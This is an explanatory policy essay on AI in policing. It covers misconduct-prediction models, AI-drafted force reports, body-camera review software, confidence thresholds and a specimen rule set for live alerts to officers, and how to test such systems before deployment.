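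The police department in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, had a threshold system (Chicago Booth Review, 2021). *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events* (Carton, Cody and colleagues, 2016) describes work with the department to replace it with a machine-learning model, which learns from past records which combinations of facts came before adverse events. Compared with the old system, the model correctly identified about 12% more of the officers who went on to have an adverse event and wrongly flagged about 32% fewer of the officers who did not.

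The later research in Chicago is more detailed. *Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024) used records on all of the city's officers from 2010 to 2018, about 12,000 to 13,000 a year. The model estimated each officer's chance of misconduct over the next two years from past complaints, use-of-force reports, arrests, attendance, current assignment and years of service. The main measure of on-duty misconduct was a sustained complaint (one that investigators upheld) about excessive force, a wrongful arrest or something similar.

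Officers in the top 1% of predicted risk were 6.7 times as likely as the average officer to have a sustained complaint of on-duty misconduct within two years. But only 1.9% of all officers had one, so the rate in the top 1% was about 13%, or about 16 of roughly 125 officers. A supervisor therefore has good reason to talk to a flagged officer and offer training or counselling, but the flag is a poor basis for discipline.

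Most misconduct also comes from officers whom the model doesn't rank as high-risk. The top 5%, about 600 officers, accounted for around 22% of on-duty misconduct. Stoddard and colleagues assume that training could cut misconduct by 20%, citing the Sit-D trial. If it did so for those 600 officers, the department's on-duty misconduct would fall by about 4.4%, which is a modest gain but would require training only 5% of officers.

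The 20% is also the least certain number in the calculation. Sit-D reduced non-lethal force among Chicago officers in general, but the trial didn't test it on officers a model had flagged. Those officers might benefit more because they have more room to improve, or less because their problems have other causes. Officers at high risk on duty also tend to be at high risk of off-duty complaints about domestic incidents, alcohol and drugs. For some of them, help with trauma or addiction may be more useful than a course on decision-making.

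A simple count of complaints over the past two years worked nearly as well as the full model. South Seattle Emerald (2024) reports that a trained model does better only in departments with more than about 500 officers, and even with 1,000 officers its advantage is about two percentage points. Departments with fewer than 500 officers account for around 60% of killings by police in the United States, so many of the departments that most need early warning could count complaints in a spreadsheet instead of using a trained model.

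Officers object that risk scores penalize hard work, because officers who make more arrests attract more complaints. Stoddard and colleagues found that common measures of activity explained less than half of the variation in predicted on-duty risk. Removing the link between activity and predicted risk only modestly changed which officers ranked as high-risk. The objection is therefore partly right, and a supervisor should look at an officer's workload before reacting to a flag.

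The model also passed a common test for racial bias. Officers of different racial groups with the same predicted risk had similar rates of recorded misconduct. That test can't detect bias in the records themselves. Investigators upheld only 3.1% of on-duty complaints. If they were more willing to uphold complaints against Black officers, the model would learn to rate those officers as riskier and still pass the test.

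### When AI drafts the report

After using force, an officer has to report what happened, and software can now draft that report from her body-camera recording. This creates a problem specific to force, because American courts judge force by what the officer knew and perceived, while the draft contains what the microphone picked up. It may include words she never heard and leave out the movement that made her fire.

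If the officer reads the AI's draft before giving her own account, it may also change what she remembers. Psychologists have long known that people absorb later information into their memories. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* points out that drafting from video without the officer's input leaves no chance to record her experience before the text influences it. She could avoid this by dictating her account first and letting nobody overwrite it. Any differences between her account and the recording would then stay visible.

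Some agencies restrict AI report-writing software to minor cases. In 2024 the Associated Press reported that police in Oklahoma City used Axon's Draft One only for incidents without arrests, felonies or violent crimes, while officers in Lafayette, Indiana, could use it for any case. Oklahoma City's rule would exclude most uses of force, but it would miss a case where an officer grabs someone during a minor call and then lets him go. A department that wants to keep AI out of force reports should exclude any encounter in which an officer used force, whatever the call was about.

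Officers can miss serious errors in AI-written reports. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked experienced officers to correct reports that contained invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. In the garden case, a statement like that could make an unlawful shooting look lawful. The officers in the study had no training in editing AI text and were taking part in an exercise, so they may have been less careful than usual.

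A change in the order of events could matter just as much. If the officer shouts at the man and he then steps forward, her shout may have provoked him. A report that puts his step first makes the shout look like a response to a threat.

The usual argument for accepting these risks is that AI saves time. Truleo and Axon have claimed time savings of 80% to 90%. In a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports, *No Man's Hand* (2024) found that AI assistance did not significantly reduce writing time. The software has improved since then, and the time saved probably depends on the kind of report. Force reports are a poor choice for saving time because they make up a small share of an officer's paperwork and are the most likely to end up in court.

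### Surveillance and control of the footage

Police unions have fought automated review. When Seattle's officers learned from the media in 2023 that their department was trying Truleo, their union president, Mike Solan, accused the department's leaders of "spying on us". The department cancelled the contract. Solan told NPR that he doesn't oppose Truleo itself but wants its use to be part of the union's contract negotiations. In Vallejo, California, the union blamed the software for inaccuracies and labour violations, and the police department there also dropped it.

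Tassone replies that nothing officers say on camera is private, and that his own emails were monitored for 20 years when he worked on Wall Street. This is a good answer to the privacy complaint, especially as police can use force and most employees can't, but it doesn't address the one about inaccuracy. An officer whose career may depend on a rating should be able to see the clip behind it and challenge the label. Tassone himself says the product works best where officers know about it and can see how it rates them.

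Departments that drop the software also lose a way to detect misconduct. Truleo had flagged a recording of a Seattle officer mocking a woman's death, months before the footage caused a public scandal.

The cameras also record people who never agreed to take part in a review of police conduct, including the man in the garden and his sister. Once software has transcribed the footage, police could search the transcripts for what residents said in their own homes. Truleo says it removes personal details automatically. The Policing Project wants firmer rules that forbid departments from using these tools for surveillance if they adopted them for accountability.

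Departments usually decide which footage the public sees, and a police force could publicise rising professionalism scores while withholding its worst recordings. Tassone told MIT Technology Review that Truleo had found uses of force that officers hadn't documented, but he gave no examples and said he didn't know what departments did about them. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil-liberties evaluation of Truleo that Arnold Ventures also funded, proposes treating footage as "civic data" that belongs to the public. Releasing all of it would expose people on some of the worst days of their lives, so a more realistic way to do this is to give access to courts, approved researchers and independent monitors, as in the New York study.

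Defence lawyers already have their own tools for reviewing footage. In Wisconsin, a lawyer used a program called JusticeText to transcribe 40 hours of police video. In one recording, an investigator told a witness that he was speaking vaguely because he didn't want something on record. In March 2024 the judge dismissed the case, finding that the investigator's actions had irreparably harmed the defence.

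Such a search works only if the camera was on. Review software can flag recordings in which an officer muted the sound, and a department can compare its dispatch log with its video archive to find calls with no recording. Among those calls, a supervisor should first review the ones in which an officer reported using force.

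## Writing the intervention rules

Software that reviews footage overnight can flag too much without doing much harm, because a supervisor can close the clip, but an officer at a scene can't unhear a warning. Any system that sends her messages therefore needs a written intervention rule that sets out when to send a message and when not to, what it may say, and who receives it. The hardest part to write is the confidence threshold for warning her of a weapon.

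### How sure is sure enough

Suppose the software detects something in the man's hand that might be a knife. Let p be the chance that a warning would be right, B the harm that a correct warning would avert, and H the harm that a false one would cause. On average, sending the warning averts p × B of harm and causes (1 − p) × H, so it is worth sending only if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms in p gives p × (H + B) > H. The threshold, p*, is therefore

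p* = H ÷ (H + B)

If a correct warning averts ten times as much harm as a false one causes, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If it averts only twice as much, the threshold is 1/3, or 33%.

Doctors have reasoned this way for decades. *The threshold model revisited* credits the idea to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how likely a disease must be before treating it is better than not treating it. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the formula to teams that screen warnings of cyberattacks. It counts a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives the 9% threshold.

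The weapon detector whose alerts are right 18% of the time passes the first test and fails the second. Of 100 such alerts, 18 are correct and 82 are false. If each correct alert averts ten units of harm (B) and each false one causes one (H), the alerts avert 180 units and cause 82. If B is two, they avert only 36 and still cause 82. They break even when B is about 4.6 times H. Testing the software can't show whether B is above that, so someone has to decide how to weigh an officer's better chance of avoiding a knife against the harm of pointing a gun at a man with a phone.

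The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the ratio of harms that a threshold implies. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. His choice implies that he thinks a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In the same way, a vendor that ships a detector with a preset threshold has already weighed the officer's safety against the other person's. A department can calculate the vendor's ratio and decide whether it agrees.

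Each alert has to pass the test by itself. A set of alerts that averages 18% may include some at 5% and others at 60%, and the weak ones should not be sent even when the average clears the threshold. This requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 60% of the alerts scored at 60% turn out to be correct, and raw scores often aren't calibrated. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that warns drivers of hidden hazards. Adjusting its scores against past results cut the average gap between scores and actual outcomes from about 17 percentage points to 3.

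### What a warning adds, and who pays for a false one

B is only the harm that the warning itself averts, which is zero if the officer would have seen the knife anyway. In the experiment with a handgun on the dashboard, a third of experienced officers missed it, so only that third would have learned anything new from a correct alert. If an overlooked gun is ten times as bad as a false alarm, B falls to about 3.3 times H, the threshold rises from 9% to 23%, and the 18% alert no longer meets it. The officer in the garden is already looking for a knife, so B is probably even smaller for her.

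A correct alert can add little to what people already notice. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a Copenhagen trial of software that analysed emergency calls as they happened and flagged likely cardiac arrests. Its alerts were right 17.8% of the time, almost the same rate as the invented weapon detector's. The researchers randomised whether the dispatcher saw the alert for each flagged call. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the cardiac arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the correct alerts were for arrests that dispatchers would have recognised anyway, and dispatchers missed 22 of 318 arrests even with the alert on the screen.

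The harm from a false alert (H) was small in Copenhagen too. A false alert could send an ambulance to someone who didn't need one, and the researchers estimated that obeying every alert would have raised the number of ambulances sent by 2.7%. When false alerts do so little harm, obeying the software can be worthwhile even if four out of five alerts are wrong. A false weapon alert can lead to a shooting, so the same precision justifies much less action.

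The formula treats all the harm as if one person bore it. That is true for the biopsy patient, who would bear the harm of either a missed cancer or a needless operation. In the garden, the officer gets most of the benefit of a correct warning and the man bears most of the harm of a false one. The officer might reasonably choose a threshold of 5% and the man 50%.

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) sets thresholds for public hazard warnings by asking the community how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In its example, people in a town consider a miss about as bad as a false alarm for a moderate event, three times as bad for a severe one and four times as bad for an extreme one, so the warning thresholds are probabilities of 50%, 25% and 20%. Those residents face both kinds of mistake. In policing, the two kinds can fall on different people, so a department would have to ask both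 officers and the people most likely to have a gun pointed at them, and it shouldn't expect the two groups to agree.

Such groups can at least work together. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) brought together 15 British police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics to rate the risk of 13 police uses of AI. The participants rejected only three outright, and repeatedly asked whether a tool works and whether everyone would benefit. The list didn't include live advice on force, and most participants already worked on race and policing, so the workshop can't show what the wider public would accept. Whoever approves the rules could still use the method to choose the ratio of B to H, and should write that ratio down.

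Too many false alarms also make officers stop listening. *Evidence of Absence* sets a limit on false alarms first and then finds a threshold that meets it. But a limit of 1% of the short time windows in a recording still produced 58 false alarms per hour of safe driving, a rough figure based on about six minutes of recordings. A police rule should state its limit in alerts per shift, which officers can picture. With ten encounters a shift, the 18% detector would give an officer a false alert about once every five shifts and a correct one about once every 22 shifts.

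### Four rule sets in one garden

A department could allow no live advice, or only answers to officers' questions. It could also allow unprompted messages that favour restraint, or both those messages and warnings of threats. The table applies each of these four rule sets to an invented version of the garden call in which the man is holding a phone. The dispatcher can use the radio under all four.

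| Moment | No live advice | Answers on request | Restraint prompts only | Threat warnings too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer starts across the lawn | Nothing | Nothing unless she asks | "Second car one minute away" | "Second car one minute away" |
| The software scores the phone as a possible knife | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | "Possible knife" |
| The sister finds the knife in the sink | Radio call | Radio call | Radio call and "Caller has found the knife" | Radio call and "Caller has found the knife" |
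| The partner keeps kneeling on the man's back after handcuffing him | Nothing | Nothing | "Handcuffed 30 seconds. Ambulance two minutes away" | "Handcuffed 30 seconds. Ambulance two minutes away" |

There is a good case for giving officers no live advice. Two training courses reduced force without it, and correct information before arrival reduced mistaken shootings in a simulator. A department can pursue both without giving officers more to attend to at the hardest point of an encounter. Nobody has shown that live advice would add to those gains. Even the Copenhagen dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics working at a screen in no physical danger, did not clearly benefit from it. An officer who gets no advice can't overtrust it, and investigators don't have to work out afterwards what she heard and whether she believed it.

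But giving no live advice can also get people hurt. Under this rule set, the system would not alert an officer to a gun she has overlooked on the dashboard, or interrupt a partner who is still kneeling on a man's back. Those cases are serious enough to justify testing the alternatives, but a department should stay with no live advice until one of them does better in a trial.

Answering an officer's questions carries little risk, but it changes almost nothing in the table, because she can't ask about what she hasn't noticed. Policy answers can distract her on a dangerous call, so the system could give them on the way there and stop once she arrives.

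Threat warnings have the most obvious appeal. R Street Institute (2025) wants body cameras to inform decisions "in the moment, when it matters most", and imagines an officer whose camera vibrates and beeps as she approaches a small gathering. If the man in the garden were hiding a real knife that her partner's camera could see but the officer could not, the software would warn her only under the fourth rule set. In the table's version, the man is holding a phone, and the software tells her it may be a knife, perhaps just as he lifts it to his ear.

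### Should the software prompt only restraint?

The third rule set is deliberately lopsided. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose something similar for missiles, where people choose the target and the AI can only call off the attack, for example if it detects an unexpected Red Cross symbol or a sign of surrender. They argue that a short list of things a weapon must not hit is much easier to program than a full judgment about what it may hit. The same is true of police force, because a computer can track where the second car is but nobody can reduce "reasonable" to a formula.

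The stronger reason for asymmetry in policing is that some wrong messages do more harm than others. If the second car is really three minutes away, the officer waits behind cover for longer than she expected, but if the "possible knife" is really a phone, the man may die. The restraint prompts in the table also rely on facts that somebody has reported or a device has measured, so p is close to 1.

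Designers should sort messages by the harm they do when they are wrong. "Both hands empty" favours less force, but it belongs with the threat warnings because an error in either can do similar harm.

Officers can fairly object that restraint prompts might get them hurt. An officer who hesitates may be stabbed, which is a more serious risk than losing a target when a missile calls off an attack. Officer injuries did not rise in the main training trials, but those officers had practised judging when it was safe to wait, which is different from hearing a prompt in the middle of a call. Waiting can also endanger someone else. If the man has gone indoors and his sister is screaming, the prompt "second car one minute away" could lead the officer to leave her alone with him for that minute.

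The rules should therefore stop the prompts when anyone is in immediate danger. Police1's *From record button to real time intelligence* describes cameras that start recording when an officer draws a gun, fires a Taser, or gets into a struggle or a foot chase, and the same signals could silence the system. The drawback is that an officer may keep her gun out for twenty minutes while she talks to someone, and with the system silent all that time, a dispatcher would still have to radio her that the knife was in the sink.

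The other objection, that a department could not justify withholding a warning about a threat it knew of, is harder to answer. The department might have to tell an officer's family that the software had flagged the gun but that, under the rules, the officer was not warned. An unchecked alert that is right 18% of the time does not amount to knowing about a threat, and a department that sends every such alert may one day have to face the family of a man shot because his phone was mistaken for a gun. But once a person has looked at the video and seen a gun, the department can no longer say it didn't know. In the earlier example, a human check raised precision to 68%, which clears the threshold even if B is only twice H.

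The asymmetry is a good rule for software output that nobody has checked, but not for threats that a person has confirmed. So the software should send alerts about possible weapons to the control room, where the threshold can be low because a false alarm takes a few seconds of someone's attention. Staff who see a gun should radio the officers at once, as they would without the software. The warning will sometimes take half a minute to reach the officers, and some will encounter the gun first.

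Prompts about a colleague's force are hard to trigger reliably. Software can't determine whether force is excessive, and the EgoPolice tests showed that it can miss even basic actions like handcuffing. A timer that starts when an officer says "handcuffed" on the radio would be more reliable.

The prompt also has to reach someone who can act on it. While a Minneapolis officer knelt on George Floyd in 2020, a junior colleague asked whether they should turn Floyd on his side, and the officer refused. A dispatcher watching a street camera phoned a sergeant with her concerns, but nobody with authority over the officer intervened in time. A reminder sent only to the officers might have failed too, so the system should also send the prompt to a supervisor.

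### What the system may say

The system should never recommend force. The formula can't justify such a recommendation, because nobody can measure how often the judgment "force is necessary" is right when officers and the people they restrain disagree about it. There is also evidence that people follow recommendations too readily.

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis. For each call, participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Without AI advice, they showed no bias against Black or Muslim men. The researchers then trained a language model to suggest the police more often for those men. When the model's advice took the form "you should call for police help", participants'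 decisions became biased, and their odds of calling the police were about 50% higher for Black men than for white men. When the same model only "flagged this call for risk of violence", the gap disappeared.

Softer wording weakened good advice too. Clinicians followed an unbiased model's flags to some extent, but the other participants largely ignored them. The experiment took place online, without time pressure, so the effect on officers at a scene could be larger or smaller. "Risk of violence" is still a prediction, and a police rule should go further by allowing only facts that a camera or clock could record or a named person could report. That would permit "second car one minute away" but not "wait".

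Facts can also sway an officer. The philosophical paper *Owning Decisions* argues that even descriptive systems favour certain goals and values. A system that reports the missing knife but not the three nights without sleep makes the man seem more dangerous, even if everything it reports is true. The rules should specify which facts the system must report together.

When the software's assessment is uncertain, it should send the officer nothing. A message reporting uncertainty would give the officer in the garden one more thing to interpret while the man is moving. *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with British criminal investigators, one of whom would prefer a tool to show when it is uncertain. That makes sense for an investigator, who can look for more evidence.

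An officer might take the lack of an alert to mean that the person she faces is unarmed, when the software may not even be running. In Copenhagen, the dispatchers' software was down for a quarter of all calls, and they couldn't tell whether it was working unless an alert appeared. Officers should learn in training not to infer anything from the lack of an alert, and a small light on the camera could show when the system is off.

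### Switching it off and keeping a log

An officer should be able to mute the system at any moment without giving a reason, because only she knows whether it is stopping her from hearing the man. Muting should silence only her earpiece, while the log and the supervisor's messages continue, so that she can't mute a reminder about her own use of force for everyone else.

R Street Institute's *Unlocking the full potential of body cameras with artificial intelligence* reports that police unions are wary of a "digital supervisor" that micromanages officers. They have a point, since officers who expect discipline for ignoring a prompt will either obey bad prompts or mute them all. The rules should say that ignoring a prompt is not misconduct in itself, and that following one is not a defence in itself.

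The Copenhagen researchers logged the time of every alert, including those that dispatchers ignored and those the trial had hidden, which let them calculate what the alerts would have achieved if everyone had obeyed them. A police log needs more detail because someone may have to challenge it in court. Mustafa and Husain argue that a person contesting an AI-generated claim needs to know that AI produced it, which stretch of footage it relies on, which version of the model was running and how often it errs in similar conditions. The log should also record the exact words that reached the officer and when she heard them.

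If the system logs the alerts it withholds, a lawyer investigating an officer's stabbing may find that the software scored a "possible knife" but didn't alert the officer. The log should therefore also show how many similar alerts the system withheld that month and how many of them were wrong. Without those numbers, it looks as if somebody suppressed a correct warning.

### When errors fall unevenly

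The same threshold can justify sending alerts for one group of people but not for another. The detector in the earlier example has a false-alarm rate of 1% for one group and 3% for another. If it catches 90% of guns in both groups and one encounter in 200 involves a gun, its alerts are right 31% of the time for the first group and 13% for the second. At a threshold of 20%, only the first group's alerts are worth sending.

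It is better to hold back a type of alert until it passes testing for the worst-served group than to set a separate threshold for each group. Separate thresholds would require software to guess people's race in real time, which few communities would accept. Holding back alerts does mean that officers lose some useful ones about everyone else.

Human dispatchers are biased too, but their advice may affect outcomes less than equally biased advice from an algorithm. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* found this difference in a simulation. People's advice varies, which partly reduces the effect of their bias, whereas an algorithm repeats the same bias every time. The simulation did not involve real dispatchers, but the mechanism is plausible for an alert that goes to every officer in a city.

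Speech recognition's reliability depends on the setting as well as race. Shouting and crowd noise make it less reliable, which Mustafa and Husain warn could matter at protests. A department could switch off any message that depends on speech recognition when policing a crowd.

### How officers and the public adapt

Officers who get a reminder about the second car on every call may stop asking where it is. Galliott and Scholz warn that people who rely on machines for difficult decisions may lose the skill of making them. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Haque, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) describes a related habit among 60 people in Milwaukee who tried a crime-mapping tool. The law enforcement participants often accepted the first map it showed, while community members and technical experts were more inclined to change the settings. Only seven participants worked in law enforcement, and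 none was deciding whether to use force. Even so, a department could run regular exercises with the system off to check whether officers still ask the questions it used to answer for them.

People will also learn what triggers a message, and may fake it. Galliott and Scholz consider an enemy who paints a red cross on a weapons store. They answer that their system would react only to a symbol the planners hadn't expected, and would log the event for review. Faking a trigger for a restraint prompt gains little, since a man who pretends to be ill gets an ambulance and a few minutes' delay. Threat warnings are easier to abuse. An officer who shouts "drop the knife" at a man with a phone could set off an alert that later appears to support her account.

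Rewards can also distort officers' behaviour. A former officer quoted in A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Is Appearing On Police Body Cameras* says some tools recognise de-escalation in real time and reward officers for it, which encourages them to try it more often. But as with Truleo's scores, some officers may simply learn to do what the software rewards.

The software itself will change, and every update can alter the error rates on which the threshold depends. A live system should therefore keep one fixed version until someone has tested the next. One investigator whom Nowack and colleagues interviewed wanted tools to adapt to new kinds of information, though "not week by week".

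### A specimen rule set

This illustrative policy is untested, and its numbers are invented. It assumes that restraint prompts have already done better than no live advice in a trial.

1. The system reports facts. It never recommends, approves or ranks a use of force.
2. It may send officers on the scene three kinds of unprompted message: when other units and the ambulance will arrive, corrections that a dispatcher has confirmed, and the time since an officer reported handcuffing someone. The last goes to the supervisor as well, at 30 and 60 seconds.
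3. It sends possible weapons only to the control room, and only when the chance of being right is at least 10% for every group in the department's tests. Staff who can see a weapon radio the officers immediately and describe what they see.
4. Each message contains at most ten words, all of which a camera, a clock or a named person could support. "Threat", "non-compliant" and "safe" are not allowed.
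5. If the software is unsure, it sends officers nothing. Silence never means that a person is unarmed.
6. Messages to officers stop when an officer draws a weapon, struggles with someone or gives chase, or when anyone reports immediate danger. Dispatchers keep using the radio. The handcuffing timer still runs.
7. After arrival, the system answers questions about the call, the address and other units. It does not answer questions about whether force is allowed.
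8. Any officer may mute her own messages without giving a reason. The supervisor may switch the system off for the incident, and the duty commander for the whole department. The log keeps running.
9. The log records every message sent, muted or held back, with its time, wording, score, source footage and software version.
10. Ignoring a message is not misconduct in itself, and following one is not a defence in itself.
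11. If a type of message is wrong more than once per officer in 20 shifts, the department switches it off.
12. Nobody changes the software or a threshold without a new test and written approval. These rules expire after six months unless the department renews them.

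## Testing the system before and after it goes live

The specimen rules depend on a trial of restraint prompts that nobody has run yet. A department shouldn't start with that trial, because someone could get shot due to a software fault that testing on a week of recorded video would have exposed. It is safer to test the software first where it can't affect anyone, and to use it in real encounters only after it has passed those tests.

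The table lists five tests in that order, with illustrative limits in the last column. A department should write down its own limits before each test begins, because people who have spent years on a project can easily excuse a bad result. If the developers fix a fault, they should repeat the tests, starting with replay.

| Test | What happens | Result that should stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The software analyses recorded encounters | Fewer than 10% of weapon alerts are right for any group of people |
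| Simulator | Officers get correct advice, wrong advice or none | Officers with advice shoot more unarmed people, or react later to real attacks |
| Shadow mode | The software runs on live data, but nobody on the scene sees its output | Accuracy falls below the replay limit, or most messages would arrive too late to use |
| Small pilot | A few dozen officers get messages on patrol | A wrong message contributes to an injury or leads an officer to point a gun, or most officers mute the system |
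| Randomised rollout | Chance decides which shifts or stations get the system | Injuries rise, or force doesn't clearly fall |

### Replaying recorded encounters

In a replay test, the software analyses recordings that people have already labelled. A department can run two products on the same footage and compare them without putting anyone at risk.

Live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find, provides a good British example. In 2022, 401 volunteers walked repeatedly past the cameras during real deployments in London, and the police kept the video. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes running a different company's software on that footage. At a setting some forces use, with 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the software recognised 89% of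 the volunteers. It raised a false alert about once for every 5,700 passes by someone who wasn't on the list.

A street test of Corsight's software gave a much worse result. In the test, described in Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past Essex Police's camera vans. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that, at the same setting, the system recognised only 50.7% of those on the watchlist. The cameras and locations differed, the software version may have too, and the London footage was all from bright, sunny days. A buyer who had seen only the replay result would have expected the system to recognise far more people than it did.

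### How much checking each function needs

Error rates from replay can help a department decide how closely people must check the software. Mustafa and Husain propose two readiness levels. At the "Assistive" level, a person checks an output before relying on it. At the "Verify" level, a person goes back to the source to check every output that anyone uses. They put their knife-matching tool at the Assistive level, because an analyst can compare the suggested match with the knife itself. They put all AI review of body-camera footage at the Verify level.

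Under the specimen rules, alerts about possible weapons sent to the control room would belong at the Verify level, since staff must see the weapon on video before they radio anyone. The second car's arrival time could be Assistive, because a dispatcher can tell whether it looks plausible. An unchecked weapon warning sent straight to the officer fits neither level, because she can't replay the video while the man is moving, so under these rules it isn't ready for use, however well it scores in tests.

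The levels are only a proposal, and Mustafa and Husain did not measure how long checking takes or how many errors reviewers catch. A department can measure both by slipping known mistakes into the control room's queue. It should be wary of using another AI model to check outputs. The model that did this in the British pilot wrongly accepted only one of 25 unsupported events, but with so few examples, its true error rate could be as high as one in five.

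### Simulator trials

Replay measures the software's mistakes, and a simulator can show how officers respond to them. The simulator test could adapt Taylor's dispatch priming experiment. Officers would face a man who pulls out either a phone or a gun, and they would be randomly assigned to receive correct advice, wrong advice or none.

Software that only warns of weapons can't reduce mistaken shootings in this test, because it never identifies an object as a phone. It can only help when the man is armed, and in that case all of Taylor's officers fired anyway. A trial that counted only who fired could detect the harm but not the benefit. Trials should also record how quickly officers fired and whether they had taken cover.

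Taylor's percentages were each based on about 50 officers, which was enough to detect a jump in mistaken shootings from 28% to 62%. A rise from 28% to 40% would still be disastrous on the street, but a study would need about 240 officers in each group to detect it reliably.

In the simulator part of the Sit-D trial, Dube and colleagues took two precautions worth copying. The instructors who scored the officers didn't know who had taken the course, and nobody debriefed officers afterwards, since a debrief would have trained the comparison group. However, Sit-D officers had already had more simulator practice than the comparison group. A software trial should give both groups the same amount of simulator practice.

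Good results in a simulator may not carry over to real encounters, because officers know they can't be stabbed there. They may also be more alert to bad advice than usual when they know researchers are watching.

### Running in shadow mode

Medical researchers call shadow mode a silent trial. *STEP* (2026), a paper on testing AI in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent trials in 16 countries. *The silent trial* explains why they matter, using the example of a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. The model scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 on new patients, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The researchers found that the patients' ages and the image format had changed, among other things. After they corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91.

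In Canada, the Edmonton Police Service announced in *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) that up to 50 officers would wear cameras that matched faces in "Silent Mode", which meant the officers would get no alerts and trained colleagues would review the matches later. A fault then stopped the matching for a week, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. It is much better to find such a fault while nobody is relying on the system.

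Shadow mode still affects the people on camera. Alberta's privacy commissioner warned that the Edmonton police had not received approval for their trial, while the police said they only had to submit a privacy assessment. A department should settle whether it needs approval before it turns the system on, even in shadow mode.

Measuring how often the software misses a gun also takes a long time. If someone is holding a gun in one of every 200 encounters, 10,000 encounters will include about 50 guns. Software that catches 45 of them has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 79% and 96%.

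### A small pilot

Forty officers would record about five uses of force in three months at the rate seen in Chicago's comparison group. That is too few to tell whether force has fallen, but a pilot of that size can show how officers use the system.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chain of clinics in Nairobi tested software that checks clinicians' notes for mistakes. Clinicians had to request feedback from the first version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The next version ran automatically, but during testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing. The developers had also considered checking the notes only when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward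 to take back. An officer who is already walking up to a house would likewise find it hard to act on a prompt to wait for a second car.

Police forces sometimes call an operation a "trial". The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’* criticises ten London trials that targeted people the police wanted, rather than volunteers. A pilot of live messages has to involve real encounters, and the people in them can't give consent, which is a reason to keep the pilot small, announce it publicly and fix the end date in advance.

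### How large a trial has to be

Suppose half of a department's officers get the system and it cuts force by 25%. If the comparison group records n uses of force, the other half will record about 0.75n, a gap of 0.25n. Chance also moves the gap. Counts of rare events typically vary by about the square root of their size, so the gap will vary by about √(n + 0.75n). For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power), at the usual 5% standard for ruling out chance, the gap must be about 2.8 times that variation:

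0.25n = 2.8 × √(1.75n)

The trial needs roughly 220 uses of force in the comparison group and 165 in the group with the system.

In Chicago's comparison group, 1,000 officers recorded 38 uses of non-lethal force a month. At that rate, a department of 1,000 officers with half of them in the comparison group would need about a year to record 220 uses of force in that group, and a department of 200 would need almost five years. Shootings are too rare to test this way. A department with ten a year would have five in its comparison group and would take 44 years to reach 220.

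Even these figures are too optimistic, because they are correct only if each use of force is independent. Officers on the same shift work the same streets under the same sergeant, so their records tend to be similar. A standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of uses of force in each cluster and ρ measures how similar they are. With 30 in each cluster and a ρ of 0.02, the required sample rises from 385 uses of force to about 610, so small departments would have to run a trial together.

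### Choosing who gets the system

Giving the system to randomly chosen officers would work badly, because a partner without it would see the officer wait and might wait too. Scantlebury, McDaid and colleagues (2017), in *Undertaking a randomised controlled trial in the police setting*, faced this problem in North Yorkshire. The force's six neighbourhood areas were too few to randomise, so they randomised stations instead. They used only the two largest stations in each area because officers at small stations often cover for colleagues elsewhere.

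Unlike training, software can be switched on and off from day to day. Evaluators could randomly turn the system on or off for each shift at each station, so that everyone at a scene would be in the same condition. But officers who have learned from the prompts to wait may keep doing so when the system is off, which would make the trial understate the benefit. If officers have come to depend on the prompts, they may do worse without them, which would make it overstate the benefit. Including some stations that never get the system would help to separate these effects. A stepped-wedge rollout, in which stations adopt the system at different times and keep it, would avoid the switching, but the comparison would weaken as fewer stations remained without the system.

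Researchers should compare all officers assigned to the system, including those who mute it, with all officers who weren't, because officers who leave it on may have been more patient to begin with.

### Substitutes for shootings

No single department can measure a change in shootings, so a trial has to rely on more common outcomes. Counting how often officers point their guns is a natural choice because pointing is far more frequent than shooting and is harmful in itself. But an officer who draws early from behind a car may be acting more safely than one who keeps her gun holstered and walks up to a man. Officers could also keep their guns out but lowered, which would reduce the number of pointings without making anyone much less frightened.

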